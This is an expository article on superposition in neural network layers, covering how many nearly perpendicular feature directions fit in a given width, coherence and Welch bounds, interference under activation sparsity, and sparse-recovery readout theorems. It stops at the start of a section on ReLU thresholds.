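# What limits how many features a neural network layer can store: packing bounds, sparsity and nonlinear readout

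## What does it mean for a layer to store more features than it has dimensions?

Superposition lets a neural network layer represent more properties of its input than the layer has dimensions. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, and it is one explanation for why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. If a layer's width does not cap the number of properties it can hold, something else must, and researchers disagree about what.

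Each layer of a neural network represents the input as a list of $d$ numbers, called the activation vector, where $d$ is the layer's width or number of dimensions. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the most important activation vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the original token embedding (the vector that represents an input word or word fragment) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back, so whatever a late layer needs from an early one has to pass through those $d$ numbers. The width $d$ ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A transformer layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25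 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input whose value the network represents, such as whether a text is in French, whether it mentions a dog, or how positive its tone is. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function from texts to numbers, so its value depends only on the text, and the feature exists whether or not any model represents it.

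The usual model of how a layer holds such values is additive. Each feature $i$ has a fixed feature direction $a_i$, a vector of $d$ numbers. When the feature has value $z_i$, the layer adds $z_i$ copies of that vector to its activations. With $m$ features in all, the activation vector is

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i a_i .$$

A French text about a dog gives $h = a_{\text{French}} + a_{\text{dog}}$, plus the vectors for any other features in the text. The best-known evidence for this additive model comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The model remains a hypothesis, and some representations do not fit it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes quantities in trained language models that vary along curved paths and concepts that span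 several dimensions at once. Both sides of the argument about capacity still start from the additive model.

Features with perpendicular directions do not interfere with each other, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If one vector in such a set were a weighted sum of the others, its inner product with that sum would be zero, because its inner product with each of the others is zero. The sum is the vector itself, so the vector would have zero length, which is impossible for a direction. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, and $d$ dimensions allow at most $d$ linearly independent vectors.

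Superposition means storing more features than dimensions ($m > d$) by letting the feature directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its current form, although earlier interpretability papers had speculated about it and mathematicians had long studied the related problem of compressed sensing. The paper trained small networks to pass features through too few dimensions, and found that they kept only as many features as dimensions when every feature was always active, but stored more, with overlapping directions, as the features became rare.

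The definition concerns the directions of features, so a neuron that responds to several features doesn't show that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. If two features lie along two perpendicular neuron axes and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and rotating back undoes the change. Shi and colleagues use this case to separate superposition from polysemanticity, the tendency of one neuron to respond to several features.

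### Reading a feature back

A value stored in $h$ matters to the rest of the network only if later layers can get it out again. The simplest method is an inner product of $h$ with some fixed vector, which is also how a neuron in the next layer begins its own computation. An estimate of a feature by one such inner product is a linear readout, and it is "tied" if the fixed vector is the feature's own direction. Let every direction have length 1. The tied readout of feature $i$ is then

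$$x_i = a_i \cdot h = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j \,(a_i \cdot a_j).$$

The first term is the signal, the value we want to read out. The sum is interference, to which every other feature contributes its value multiplied by its overlap with feature $i$. The overlap $a_i \cdot a_j$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If all directions are perpendicular, the sum is zero and the readout is exact however many features are active.

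A two-dimensional layer can store three features (French, dog and question) along directions 120 degrees apart, at $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Any two of these directions have a dot product of $-0.5$.

| What the text contains | Activation vector $h$ | Readout of French | Readout of dog | Readout of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French only | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
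| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is active, its readout is correct, but the two absent features have readouts of $-0.5$. Setting negative readouts to zero would remove this error. When two features are active, each has a signal of 1 and interference of $-0.5$, so each readout is half its true value. When all three are active, their directions cancel, so the activation vector $h$ is the same as for a text with none of the features, and no method can use $h$ to tell the two texts apart.

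A feature's readout vector can differ from the feature's own direction, and sometimes this removes the interference entirely. Garg and colleagues give the example of a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap. Reading "cat" with a vector perpendicular to the "happy" direction, and "happy" with a vector perpendicular to the "cat" direction, can recover both values exactly. This doesn't work for the three features above. Their directions sum to zero, so $b \cdot a_1$, $b \cdot a_2$ and $b \cdot a_3$ also sum to zero for any readout vector $b$. A correct readout of French would have to give 1, 0 and 0 on the three single-feature texts, and those sum to 1.

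Yet the information can be there even when no inner product extracts it. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions to store red, green and blue. A dark red, with values (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon, with values (1, 2/3, 2/3), land on the same point, because adding an equal amount to all three values changes nothing. But if values are never negative and at most two of the three are nonzero, at least one value must be zero, so the point must be dark red. Subtracting the smallest of the three readouts from each and dividing by 1.5 recovers the values. In the table's second row, this correctly turns 0.5, 0.5 and $-1$ into 1, 1 and 0. The restriction rules out salmon and white, since both need all three colours.

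### Activation sparsity

The colour example worked because it restricted how many features could be active together. Activation sparsity is the general form of this restriction, in which only a small number $k$ of the $m$ features a layer represents have nonzero values on any one input. This is plausible for language because a given sentence involves very few of the subjects a model has learned about.

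Sparsity reduces interference because an inactive feature contributes nothing, however much it overlaps with the others. For example, a layer might have $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions and $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ features, about 244 per dimension, with $k = 50$ features active on each input. The formula for $x_i$ has 999,999 interference terms, but all except about 50 are zero on any given input. Elhage and colleagues add that a nonlinear step after the readout can filter out small errors.

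The ratios in this example are plausible. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a count of about twelve million interpretable features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers who made the count thought it was probably orders of magnitude too low. Such counts come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Some dictionary entries may not be features the model itself uses.

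Interference also occurs in trained language models, where it can measurably worsen predictions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN", as in ACETYLCHOLINE, to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, and there would be no reason for it to be large if the two tokens did not have to share the narrow residual stream with everything else.

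### Three meanings of "capacity"

Shi and colleagues' September 2026 survey lists seven quantities that come up in discussions of capacity, from the ratio $m/d$ to the number of Boolean functions a network can realise. Most of the disagreement is between answers to three different questions.

One question is how many directions (unit vectors) fit in $d$ dimensions if no pair may overlap by more than a fixed tolerance, say 0.05. The answer grows exponentially with $d$. It is purely geometric and doesn't depend on how many features are active or how they are read.

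A layer's capacity can also mean how many feature values one can read back from it. With unlimited numerical precision, a single number could hold any quantity of yes-or-no answers in its digits, so this count has no limit until one specifies a decoder and an acceptable error. The limit then depends on $k$ as well as $d$, and it changes with the decoder, as the three colours showed. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear readout that must work on every sparse input needs a width that grows almost with the square of $k$, whereas suitable nonlinear decoders need a width that grows only in proportion to $k$, in both cases up to logarithmic factors.

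The last is how many features a network can compute and use. A layer has to produce new features from old ones, such as "French and about a dog" from "French" and "dog". For a broad class of such tasks, Adler and Shavit prove that a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ output features, although the same neurons could represent exponentially many. Conversely, a later layer may use a feature without recovering its value to any set accuracy.

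### What the two sides claim

Counting directions is an appealing way to estimate how many features a layer can store. Each contribution to interference is a feature's value multiplied by an overlap, so small overlaps keep each contribution small. The count also requires only a width and an overlap tolerance, so we can make it for a model whose features nobody has listed. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates the tolerance from the overlaps between a model's own token embeddings. For Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 4,096 dimensions, this gives a tolerance of 0.0645 and room for roughly 40 million directions. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how much superposition is there*, calculates that ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions crowd each other less than 100,000 directions do in 768.

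The objection is that a tolerance on overlap does not determine the error of a readout. In the example layer, an active feature shares the activation vector with 49 others. In the worst case, where each of them overlaps with it by 0.0645 with the same sign and every value is 1, the interference is about 3.2 against a signal of 1. On most inputs, positive and negative terms will cancel much of this interference, but the direction count cannot be used to calculate how much because it does not depend on $k$, the number of active features. People who make this objection hold that readout and computation set the real limit, and that the direction count describes the space more than the network.

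Both sides accept that a layer has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Garg and colleagues build their linear readout from such directions. They require every overlap to be smaller than the accepted readout error divided by $k$, so that $k$ active features together cannot exceed that error. This is a much stricter packing problem than the usual one, but it still lets $m$ grow exponentially with $d$ as long as $k$ stays fixed. Guha presents the 40 million as a bound on what is geometrically possible, not a measure of how many features the model has learned, and recommends it mainly for comparing models. It remains open whether one can use a direction count to draw conclusions about a particular layer without first knowing how many features are active at once and how the next layer reads them.

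## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space?

The usual way to count nearly perpendicular directions is to choose them at random. Two random directions in a wide layer are almost always close to perpendicular, so a large random set can keep all its overlaps small. A set's coherence, written $\mu$, is the largest absolute overlap between any two of its directions. Given a maximum acceptable coherence, the question is how many directions $m$ can fit in $d$ dimensions without exceeding it.

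### Choosing directions at random

Garg and colleagues build each direction by flipping a coin to set each of its $d$ entries to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, so every vector has length 1. The overlap of two such vectors is a sum of $d$ terms, each $+1/d$ or $-1/d$ with equal chance. The overlap averages zero, and because most of the terms cancel, its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt d$, which is 1/64, or 0.0156, in the example layer.

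Much larger overlaps are possible but rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tail bound (a limit on the chance that a sum of independent terms strays far from its average), gives

$$P\big(|a_i \cdot a_j| > \mu\big) \le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

A set of $m$ directions contains fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. The chance that any pair at all overlaps by more than $\mu$ is therefore less than $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. If this number is 1 or less, some sequence of coin flips must produce a set with every overlap within the tolerance. That happens when

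$$d \ge \frac{4\ln m}{\mu^2}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad m \le e^{d\mu^2/4}.$$

A million directions with all overlaps below 0.1 need 5,526 dimensions by this formula. About 8,300 are needed for a single random draw to succeed with a probability of at least 999,999 in a million. With the same limit on overlap, every 277 additional dimensions double the number of directions, which is what people mean when they say a layer has room for exponentially many features.

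Papers often support that claim with a different result. The blog Simon Says (2025) traced one such citation back to Elhage and colleagues and found a single sentence there, citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma shows that one can map any set of points into far fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them. This is more than a packing argument needs, and it gives a much weaker guarantee at realistic widths. In 768 dimensions, at a tolerance of one third, applying the lemma directly guarantees only about 13 directions, by Luisto's rough calculation in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025), whereas the coin-flip formula guarantees 1.8 billion.

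### The worst pair and the typical direction

Solving the formula for $\mu$ gives the largest overlap to expect among $m$ random directions, about $\sqrt{4\ln m/d}$, or 0.116 for the example layer. This bound is tight. *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices* (Cai and Jiang, 2011) proves that the largest overlap in a random set converges to this value as the dimension grows, provided $\ln m$ grows more slowly than $d$. The paper's next-order correction lowers the figure for the example layer to about 0.11.

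That overlap is the largest among 500 billion pairs, and most features have no overlap that large. A single direction belongs to only $m-1$ pairs, and repeating the calculation for those gives a largest overlap of about $\sqrt{2\ln m/d}$, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. In the example layer, a typical direction overlaps with its closest neighbour by about 0.08.

The LessWrong calculation of February 2026, which compared 8,192 dimensions with 768, used this second measure, averaged over all directions. The formula gives about 0.085 for ten trillion directions in 8,192 dimensions and about 0.17 for 100,000 in 768. The overlap is smaller in the wider space, even with a hundred million times as many directions, because the logarithm of the count is only 2.6 times as large while the width is 10.7 times as large. The calculation was meant to check whether a synthetic benchmark with 16,000 features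 in 768 dimensions was crowded enough to resemble a real model. The benchmark's average largest overlap was 0.14, about what a billion random directions would have in 2,048 dimensions.

### Can careful placement do better?

One limit applies to every arrangement. Write all the overlaps in an $m \times m$ table, with each direction's overlap with itself, which is 1, on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this table add up to $m$, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero because the directions lie in $d$ dimensions. Their squares therefore add up to at least $m^2/d$, the value they reach when all $d$ are equal. The squares of the table's entries have the same total. The diagonal accounts for $m$ of it, and the other $m(m-1)$ entries must supply the rest, so at least one of them satisfies

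$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}.$$

This is the Welch bound, and Shi and colleagues give a short proof along these lines. The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives its value as approximately $1/\sqrt d$ when directions far outnumber dimensions. For the example layer it is 0.0156, about a seventh of the largest overlap in a random set.

The proof limits the average squared overlap as well as the largest one. Random directions have an average squared overlap of $1/d$, which is already close to the minimum. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, no arrangement can reduce it by more than about 0.4 per cent. Careful placement can still reduce the largest overlaps.

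The LessWrong post argued that placing directions carefully barely helps even there. Each direction excludes the others from a cap of the sphere around it, where they would be too close, and the post counted how many of these caps fit on the sphere. The result matched the $\sqrt{2\ln m/d}$ of random directions.

Mathematicians know this as the problem of spherical codes. A spherical code is a set of unit vectors in which every two are at least a given angle apart. An upper bound on its size is a number that no arrangement can exceed, however ingenious, and a lower bound is a number that some arrangement is sure to reach. (Feature directions must also avoid being nearly opposite, so they correspond to codes that contain each vector together with its negative.)

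Jenssen, Joos and Perkins (2018) explain in *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* how counting caps gives a lower bound. Suppose we add directions one at a time until no more fit. Every point of the sphere then lies inside some direction's cap, or we could add that point too. Since the caps cover the sphere, there are at least as many of them as the sphere's area divided by the area of one cap. This argument doesn't rule out arrangements with more directions, because the caps may overlap. Two directions at exactly the minimum angle lie on the edges of each other's caps. Only caps of half that radius have to be disjoint, and counting those gives an upper bound too high to be useful. For 4,096 dimensions, Luisto computes it as about $10^{711}$ directions at a tolerance of 0.1. At a tolerance of zero, where the true maximum is 4,096, the same method gives $10^{618}$. Sharper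 upper bounds exist, but Jenssen and colleagues report that at every fixed acute angle the gap between the best known upper and lower bounds is still exponential in the dimension.

The post's conclusion also has a direct counterexample at the example layer's width, $d = 4{,}096$. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008) describes sets of $d/2+1$ orthonormal bases (each a set of $d$ perpendicular directions) in which any two directions from different bases overlap by exactly $1/\sqrt d$. Sets of this size exist for certain powers of two, including 4,096, where they contain 2,049 bases and 8,392,704 directions, with no overlap larger than $1/64$, or about 0.0156. The largest overlap in a random set of that many directions would be about 0.125, eight times as large.

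Numerical searches can also find arrangements with less overlap than random directions, without using any special structure. Luisto compared random sampling, projections from higher-dimensional spaces and a method that gradually pushes directions apart. In the best arrangement of 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the largest overlap was 0.082, compared with about 0.2 for random directions. The Welch bound here is 0.034, so further improvement may be possible.

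Placement matters most when $m$ is moderate. *Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory* (2012) states that no set of more than $d^2$ directions can meet the Welch bound, and that at any fixed coherence below one half, the number of directions is at most exponential in the dimension. Garg and colleagues use a sharper result by Noga Alon, which implies that $m$ is at most about $e^{C d\mu^2 \ln(1/\mu)}$ for some constant $C$. The exponent in the random count therefore has nearly the right form, but its constant still matters because doubling the exponent squares the count.

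### The tolerance sets the count

The table shows how many directions each of the two arguments guarantees in 4,096 dimensions. The middle column is for drawing all directions at random together, and uses $e^{d\mu^2/4}$. The right-hand column is for adding directions one at a time, each outside the caps of those already there, which guarantees at least $\tfrac12 e^{d\mu^2/2}$.

| Tolerance on overlap | All at once | One at a time |
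|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 84 |
| 0.08 | 700 | 246,000 |
| 0.10 | 28,000 | 390 million |
| 0.12 | 2.5 million | 3 trillion |
| 0.15 | 10 billion | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.20 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10³⁵ |

In the middle column, relaxing the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.20 raises the number of directions from 13 to 600 quadrillion. Reaching that number at a tolerance of 0.05 would take 65,536 dimensions, sixteen times the width. The LessWrong post *Here are some simple Math facts rarely taught* similarly gives at least 3,000 directions at a tolerance of 0.1 and $10^{14}$ at 0.2 for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1,600 dimensions.

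The entries at the top of the table are small because of the method of proof. The perpendicular axes alone supply 4,096 directions at any tolerance, and the 8.4 million directions described above fit at 0.0156 and at every looser tolerance. Just below 0.0156, the Welch bound applies and the number drops sharply. At a tolerance of 0.01, it allows at most 6,936 directions in 4,096 dimensions, less than twice the number of axes. Published capacity figures for named models depend on the choice of formula as well as on the tolerance. Guha reported room for 40 million directions in Llama 2 7B at a tolerance of 0.0645, while the all-at-once argument guarantees 71 at that tolerance.

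The geometry doesn't favour a tolerance of 0.05 over one of 0.2. Luisto works mostly with tolerances of 0.1 and 0.01, and states that these values have no special meaning. Trained models don't offer an obvious value either. Luisto measured the overlaps between token embeddings in several language models and found an average of 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.02 in RoBERTa-base, although both models have 768 dimensions. A token embedding probably combines many features, so neither average shows how much overlap between two features the models tolerate.

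### What the count leaves out

Any reason for choosing a particular tolerance has to come from outside the packing problem. In the tied readout of Garg and colleagues, the tolerance is the accepted error divided by $k$, the number of active features. If the accepted error is 0.5 on values between $-1$ and 1, then 5 active features give a tolerance of 0.1, and at least 390 million directions fit in the example layer. With 50 active features, the tolerance is 0.01, and at most 6,936 directions fit in the same layer. The limit of 6,936 applies when the error guarantee must hold for even the worst combination of signs. A layer that only has to work on most inputs can hold more.

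The count leaves out feature values as well as $k$. For the same overlap, a feature with value 10 adds ten times as much interference as one with value 1, but a packing counts each as one direction. It also gives equal weight to a feature that the network needs on every input and one that hardly affects the loss (the error that training reduces).

The count also assumes that feature directions must be nearly perpendicular. The "cat" and "happy" example showed that this is unnecessary when readout vectors can differ from feature directions. In a more extreme case, Garg and colleagues construct a layer in which all the feature directions are almost parallel and a linear readout still recovers every value to within the accepted error. They add the same large vector to every feature direction in a nearly perpendicular set, and a different large vector to every readout vector. The two large vectors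 are nearly perpendicular, so adding them hardly affects the readouts. The construction fails if feature directions and readout vectors must all have length close to 1.

Different combinations of features can also add up to the same vector, even when the overlaps are small. The three directions at 120 degrees meet the Welch bound exactly and still add up to zero. In the set of 8.4 million directions, each direction is the sum of all 4,096 directions of any other basis, weighted by plus or minus 1/64. One feature at full strength can therefore produce the same activation vector as 4,096 faint ones. A decoder would have to rely on the second combination never occurring to tell them apart, and the overlaps don't show which combinations occur.

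## How much interference does a feature meet on a typical input?

On a typical input to the example layer, the other active features add an error of about 0.11 to the readout of a feature, against a signal of 1. The layer's coherence allows an error of up to about 5.8, but only if every contribution has the same sign and the largest possible size, which is almost never the case.

### When every contribution has the same sign

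Suppose $k$ features are active, each with a value of 1 or −1. Each one then contributes interference of size at most the coherence $\mu$ to any other feature. The total interference therefore has size at most $k\mu$ for an inactive feature and at most $(k-1)\mu$ for an active one, since an active feature does not interfere with itself.

The example layer's coherence of 0.116 gives the bound of 5.8 on the interference. No input to a layer with random directions reaches that bound, because only one pair of directions overlaps by as much as 0.116. If the 50 active features are the ones that overlap most with the feature we are reading, their overlaps average about 0.067, and the interference is at most about 3.3, which is still more than three times the signal.

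To tell present features from absent ones by the size of their readouts, the weakest present readout, which is at least $1-(k-1)\mu$, has to exceed the strongest absent one, which is at most $k\mu$. This is certain when

$$(2k-1)\,\mu < 1 .$$

*Average Case Analysis of Multichannel Sparse Recovery Using Convex Relaxation* (Eldar and Rauhut, 2009) gives the same condition for basis pursuit, a more elaborate decoder that reproduces the activation vector using the values with the smallest sum of absolute values. Random directions in the example layer satisfy the condition only for $k$ up to 4. The set of 8.4 million directions with a coherence of 1/64 satisfies it for $k$ up to 32. When directions far outnumber dimensions, the Welch bound keeps $\mu$ at about $1/\sqrt d$ or more, so no arrangement can extend this guarantee beyond a $k$ of order $\sqrt d$.

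Some inputs do reach the bound. Suppose the features are the 4,096 coordinate axes and the 4,096 perpendicular directions of the Walsh basis, whose entries are all $+1/64$ or $-1/64$. Some set of 64 axes has exactly the same sum as some set of 64 Walsh directions. Each of these axes overlaps with each of these Walsh directions by $+1/64$, so when the 64 axis features are active and the 64 Walsh features are absent, each of those Walsh features still has a readout of $64 \times 1/64 = 1$.

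### When the signs vary

If we instead pick 64 axes at random, each axis's overlap with a given Walsh direction is positive about half the time. The chance that all 64 are positive is less than one in 18 quintillion. Usually the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, leaving about $\sqrt{64}/64$, or one eighth.

The same calculation works for any set of directions. Write $e_i$ for the interference on feature $i$, and suppose that the signs of the active values are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. When we square the sum and average over the signs, the products of different contributions cancel and only the squares remain:

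$$\mathbb{E}\big[e_i^2\big] = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} z_j^2\,(a_i\cdot a_j)^2 \approx \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j\ \text{active}} z_j^2 = \frac{k}{d}.$$

The approximation holds because squared overlaps in a well-spread set average about $1/d$, and the last step uses values of size 1. The standard deviation of the interference is therefore about $\sqrt{k/d}$. In the example layer this is $\sqrt{50/4096}$, or 0.11, about 52 times smaller than $k\mu$. Cancellation reduces the estimate by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$, about 7, and using the typical overlap of 0.0156 instead of the largest one reduces it by another factor of about 7.

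Neither $\mu$ nor $m$ appears in the result, so adding a second million features would not change the typical interference on any one feature, as long as the number active at once stayed at 50.

The number of features matters only because every input gives the layer a million chances to make an error. The largest of $m$ roughly normal errors is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ standard deviations, which is 0.58 in the example layer. Keeping it below 0.5, so that a cut-off at half the signal separates present from absent features, requires

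$$k < \frac{d}{8\ln m},$$

or 37 active features in the example layer. With 50, about three of the million absent features would pass the cut-off on an average input. This limit is of order $d/\log m$, so at a fixed $m$ it quadruples when the width quadruples, while the worst-case limit only doubles. At 4,096 dimensions, 37 is far more than the 4 that the worst-case condition allows for random directions, but little more than the 32 it allows for the best arrangement.

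The calculation relied on randomness in both which features are active and the signs of their contributions. The table separates these two effects and gives the typical size of the interference on one feature in the example layer, with random directions, 50 active features and values of size 1.

| Which 50 features are active | Signs vary at random | All contributions have the same sign |
|---|---|---|
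| 50 chosen at random | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| The 50 that overlap most with the feature being read | 0.47 | 3.3 |

If the signs are random, the typical interference stays below half the signal even for the worst possible set of active features. Choosing the features at random is not quite enough to keep it below half when the signs are aligned.

### Theorems for most sparse inputs

Signal processing has theorems with both of these scalings, because engineers often need to recover a sparse list of values from too few measurements. Tropp's *On the Conditioning of Random Subdictionaries* studies when a set of active directions is far enough from linear dependence to solve for the values, if we already know which features are active. For evenly spread directions with a coherence of $1/\sqrt d$, this holds for every set of up to about $\sqrt d$ directions, and for most sets of up to a constant times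 $d/\log d$. The constant is poor because Tropp's proof gives a factor of about 12 inside the bound. With that factor, the result for most sets allows more directions than the result for all sets only above a width of about a million.

Knowing which features are active is usually the harder part. *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery* (2013) notes that directions must do more than preserve the lengths of most sparse vectors, and adds a condition on the overlaps between active and inactive directions. Candès and Plan (2009), in *Near-ideal model selection by ℓ1 minimization*, used the lasso for the whole task, a decoder that balances its fit to the data against the total size of the values it uses. They assumed that every set of $k$ features is equally likely and that each sign is independently positive or negative with equal probability. For random directions,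 the lasso then finds exactly the right features on most inputs with $k$ up to order $d/\log m$, as long as the active values are large enough relative to the measurement noise. They also constructed inputs on which it fails.

Random signs are a poor model of a feature such as "is written in French", whose value is zero or positive. If values cannot be negative, cancellation has to come from the overlaps. Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2009), in *Model Selection*, introduced a second measure of overlap for this purpose, the average coherence:

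$$\nu = \frac{1}{m-1}\,\max_i\,\Big|\sum_{j\neq i} a_i\cdot a_j\Big| .$$

The coherence $\mu$, also called worst-case coherence, depends only on the two directions that overlap most. The average coherence adds up the overlaps of one direction with all the others before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative overlaps cancel. It is small when the overlaps nearly cancel for every direction.

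Their decoder, one-step thresholding, computes the tied readout of every feature and keeps the features whose readout exceeds a cut-off in absolute value. The cut-off does not depend on $k$. Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010), in *Why Gabor Frames?*, prove that it finds exactly the active features with probability at least $1-6/m$ under these conditions:

- the directions satisfy $\mu \le 0.1/\sqrt{2\ln m}$ and $\nu \le \mu/\sqrt d$, with $m \ge 128$;
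- at most $d/(2\ln m)$ features are active, and every set of that size is equally likely;
- the square of the smallest active value is more than $800\,k\mu^2\ln m$ times the average square of the active values. (This is the condition without measurement noise; noise adds another.)

If all active values have the same size and $\mu$ is close to $1/\sqrt d$, the last condition limits $k$ to order $d/\log m$. For random directions, the limit drops to order $d/(\log m)^2$ because their coherence is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln m}$.

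The proof fixes the $k$ values and randomly assigns them to features. Averaged over all assignments, the interference on a readout is at most the average coherence $\nu$ times the sum of the absolute values. The proof then reveals the active features one at a time, and each step changes the expected interference by at most $\mu$ times a few of the values. Azuma's inequality, a tail bound for sums with limited steps, then shows that the total rarely differs from its average by much more than $\mu\sqrt k$. A union bound over the $m$ readouts adds the logarithm.

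In *Two are better than one*, Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon (2011) explain that, for any fixed list of values, the guarantee covers most ways of assigning those values to features. A different list may fail on different assignments, so there may be no feature sets that work for all values. "Most" also assumes that every set of $k$ features is equally likely. If a network's real inputs favour some sets over others, a rare exception in the theorem could be a common input in practice.

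The theorem does not cover the example layer. With a million features, it requires a coherence of at most 0.019, and the looser 2009 version requires at most 0.085, but the layer's coherence is 0.116. The set of 8.4 million directions has a low enough coherence, but at 4,096 dimensions the theorem's condition on the values fails even for a single active feature. For the theorem to cover 50 active features out of a million, the layer would need about 550,000 dimensions, whereas the estimate $d > 8k\ln m$ gives about 5,500.

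Simulations come much closer to the estimate than to the theorem. Bajwa and colleagues attribute the large constant to loose steps in their proof. When they ran the decoder on 994,009 directions in 997 complex dimensions, no absent features passed the cut-off, even after they lowered its factor of 10 to about 1.2. In *Average Performance Analysis for Thresholding*, Schnass and Vandergheynst tested a version that keeps the $k$ largest readouts. They used two perpendicular bases in 256 to 4,096 dimensions, with 1,000 random inputs at each setting. Recovery scaled with $d/\log m$, and the constant that fit their results was about 40 times better than the one they could prove. At 4,096 dimensions, their formula gives about 136 active features, while the worst-case condition allows 23.

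### When the typical estimate fails

If the directions share a common component, every overlap shifts the same way and the interference no longer cancels. Suppose the overlaps in the example layer average 0.02 instead of zero. This average is barely larger than a typical random overlap and far below the layer's coherence, but with 50 active features of value 1 it adds $50 \times 0.02 = 1$ to every readout, as much as the signal. GPT-2's token embeddings have an average overlap of 0.27, which suggests that directions in trained models can share such a component.

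If the total activity is steady, a shared component adds the same amount to every readout, and a constant bias can subtract it. When the number of active features varies between inputs, the right bias varies too. Another remedy is to reverse some of the directions. Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon give an algorithm that lowers the average coherence this way without changing $\mu$, since reversing a direction changes the sign of its overlaps but not their size.

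Unequal values are a problem even for perfectly spread directions. The variance of the interference grows with the sum of the squared values, so one feature with a value of 10 contributes as much as 100 features with a value of 1. Adding one feature with a value of 10 to 49 ordinary ones in the example layer raises the typical interference from 0.11 to 0.19. The strong feature's closest neighbour overlaps with it by about 0.08, so it receives an error of about 0.8 from that feature alone. Bajwa and colleagues prove that when values are unequal, their decoder finds the features whose energy is well above the average and reports no absent ones, but it can miss the weaker ones.

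The theorems above that choose the active features at random also assume that all features are equally common and, apart from the fixed total, active independently. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) extends results like Tropp's to features with unequal frequencies. Features that tend to occur together interfere more if their directions also overlap, because the active set is then closer to the case in the bottom row of the table.

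Near-duplicates can interfere strongly even when features are independent. Tropp's example is a layer containing two copies of the same set of $d$ perpendicular directions. Its squared overlaps average about $1/d$, as in a good arrangement, but a random active set is likely to contain both copies of some direction once $k$ reaches the order of $\sqrt d$. In 4,096 dimensions with 50 active features, this would happen on about one input in seven. *Conditioning of incoherent sub-dictionaries sampled from a coherent dictionary* (2026) studies random subsets of sets that contain strongly overlapping directions. A single such pair would violate a condition on $\mu$ for the full set.

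### Inputs on which the interference adds up

For random inputs to the example layer, interference as large as the signal is about nine standard deviations from zero. The chance that a given absent feature receives that much is less than one in $10^{19}$, so even with a million features, a random input would almost never cause that much interference in any of the absent ones. However, there are about $3\times10^{235}$ ways to choose 50 features from a million, and for any given absent feature, around $10^{216}$ of these combinations would make it appear fully present.

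An adversary who knows the feature directions can construct one of these sets by computing how much every other feature overlaps with a target feature and picking those that overlap most. Fifteen features chosen this way, each with a value of 1, are enough to give the absent target a readout of 1. The 1,000 features that overlap most with the target have the same effect with a value of only 0.019 each, which can be too faint to notice individually.

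This is one reason researchers have linked superposition to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that cause a network to make a mistake. Shi and colleagues list adversarial vulnerability among the phenomena superposition might explain. The calculation shows only that suitable combinations of features exist, and an attacker also needs an input that activates them. Finding one may be easier with images, where every pixel can change slightly, than with text, where the smallest change is a different token.

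## What does a ReLU or a threshold remove?

In the example layer, a cut-off at half the signal reduces the total squared error of the million readouts from about 12,200 to about 3. It removes the small errors on absent features, which make up nearly all of the total. Neural networks usually do something similar with a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If the layer first adds a negative constant, called a bias, to the readout, the ReLU also sets small positive numbers to zero.

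### Two features in one dimension

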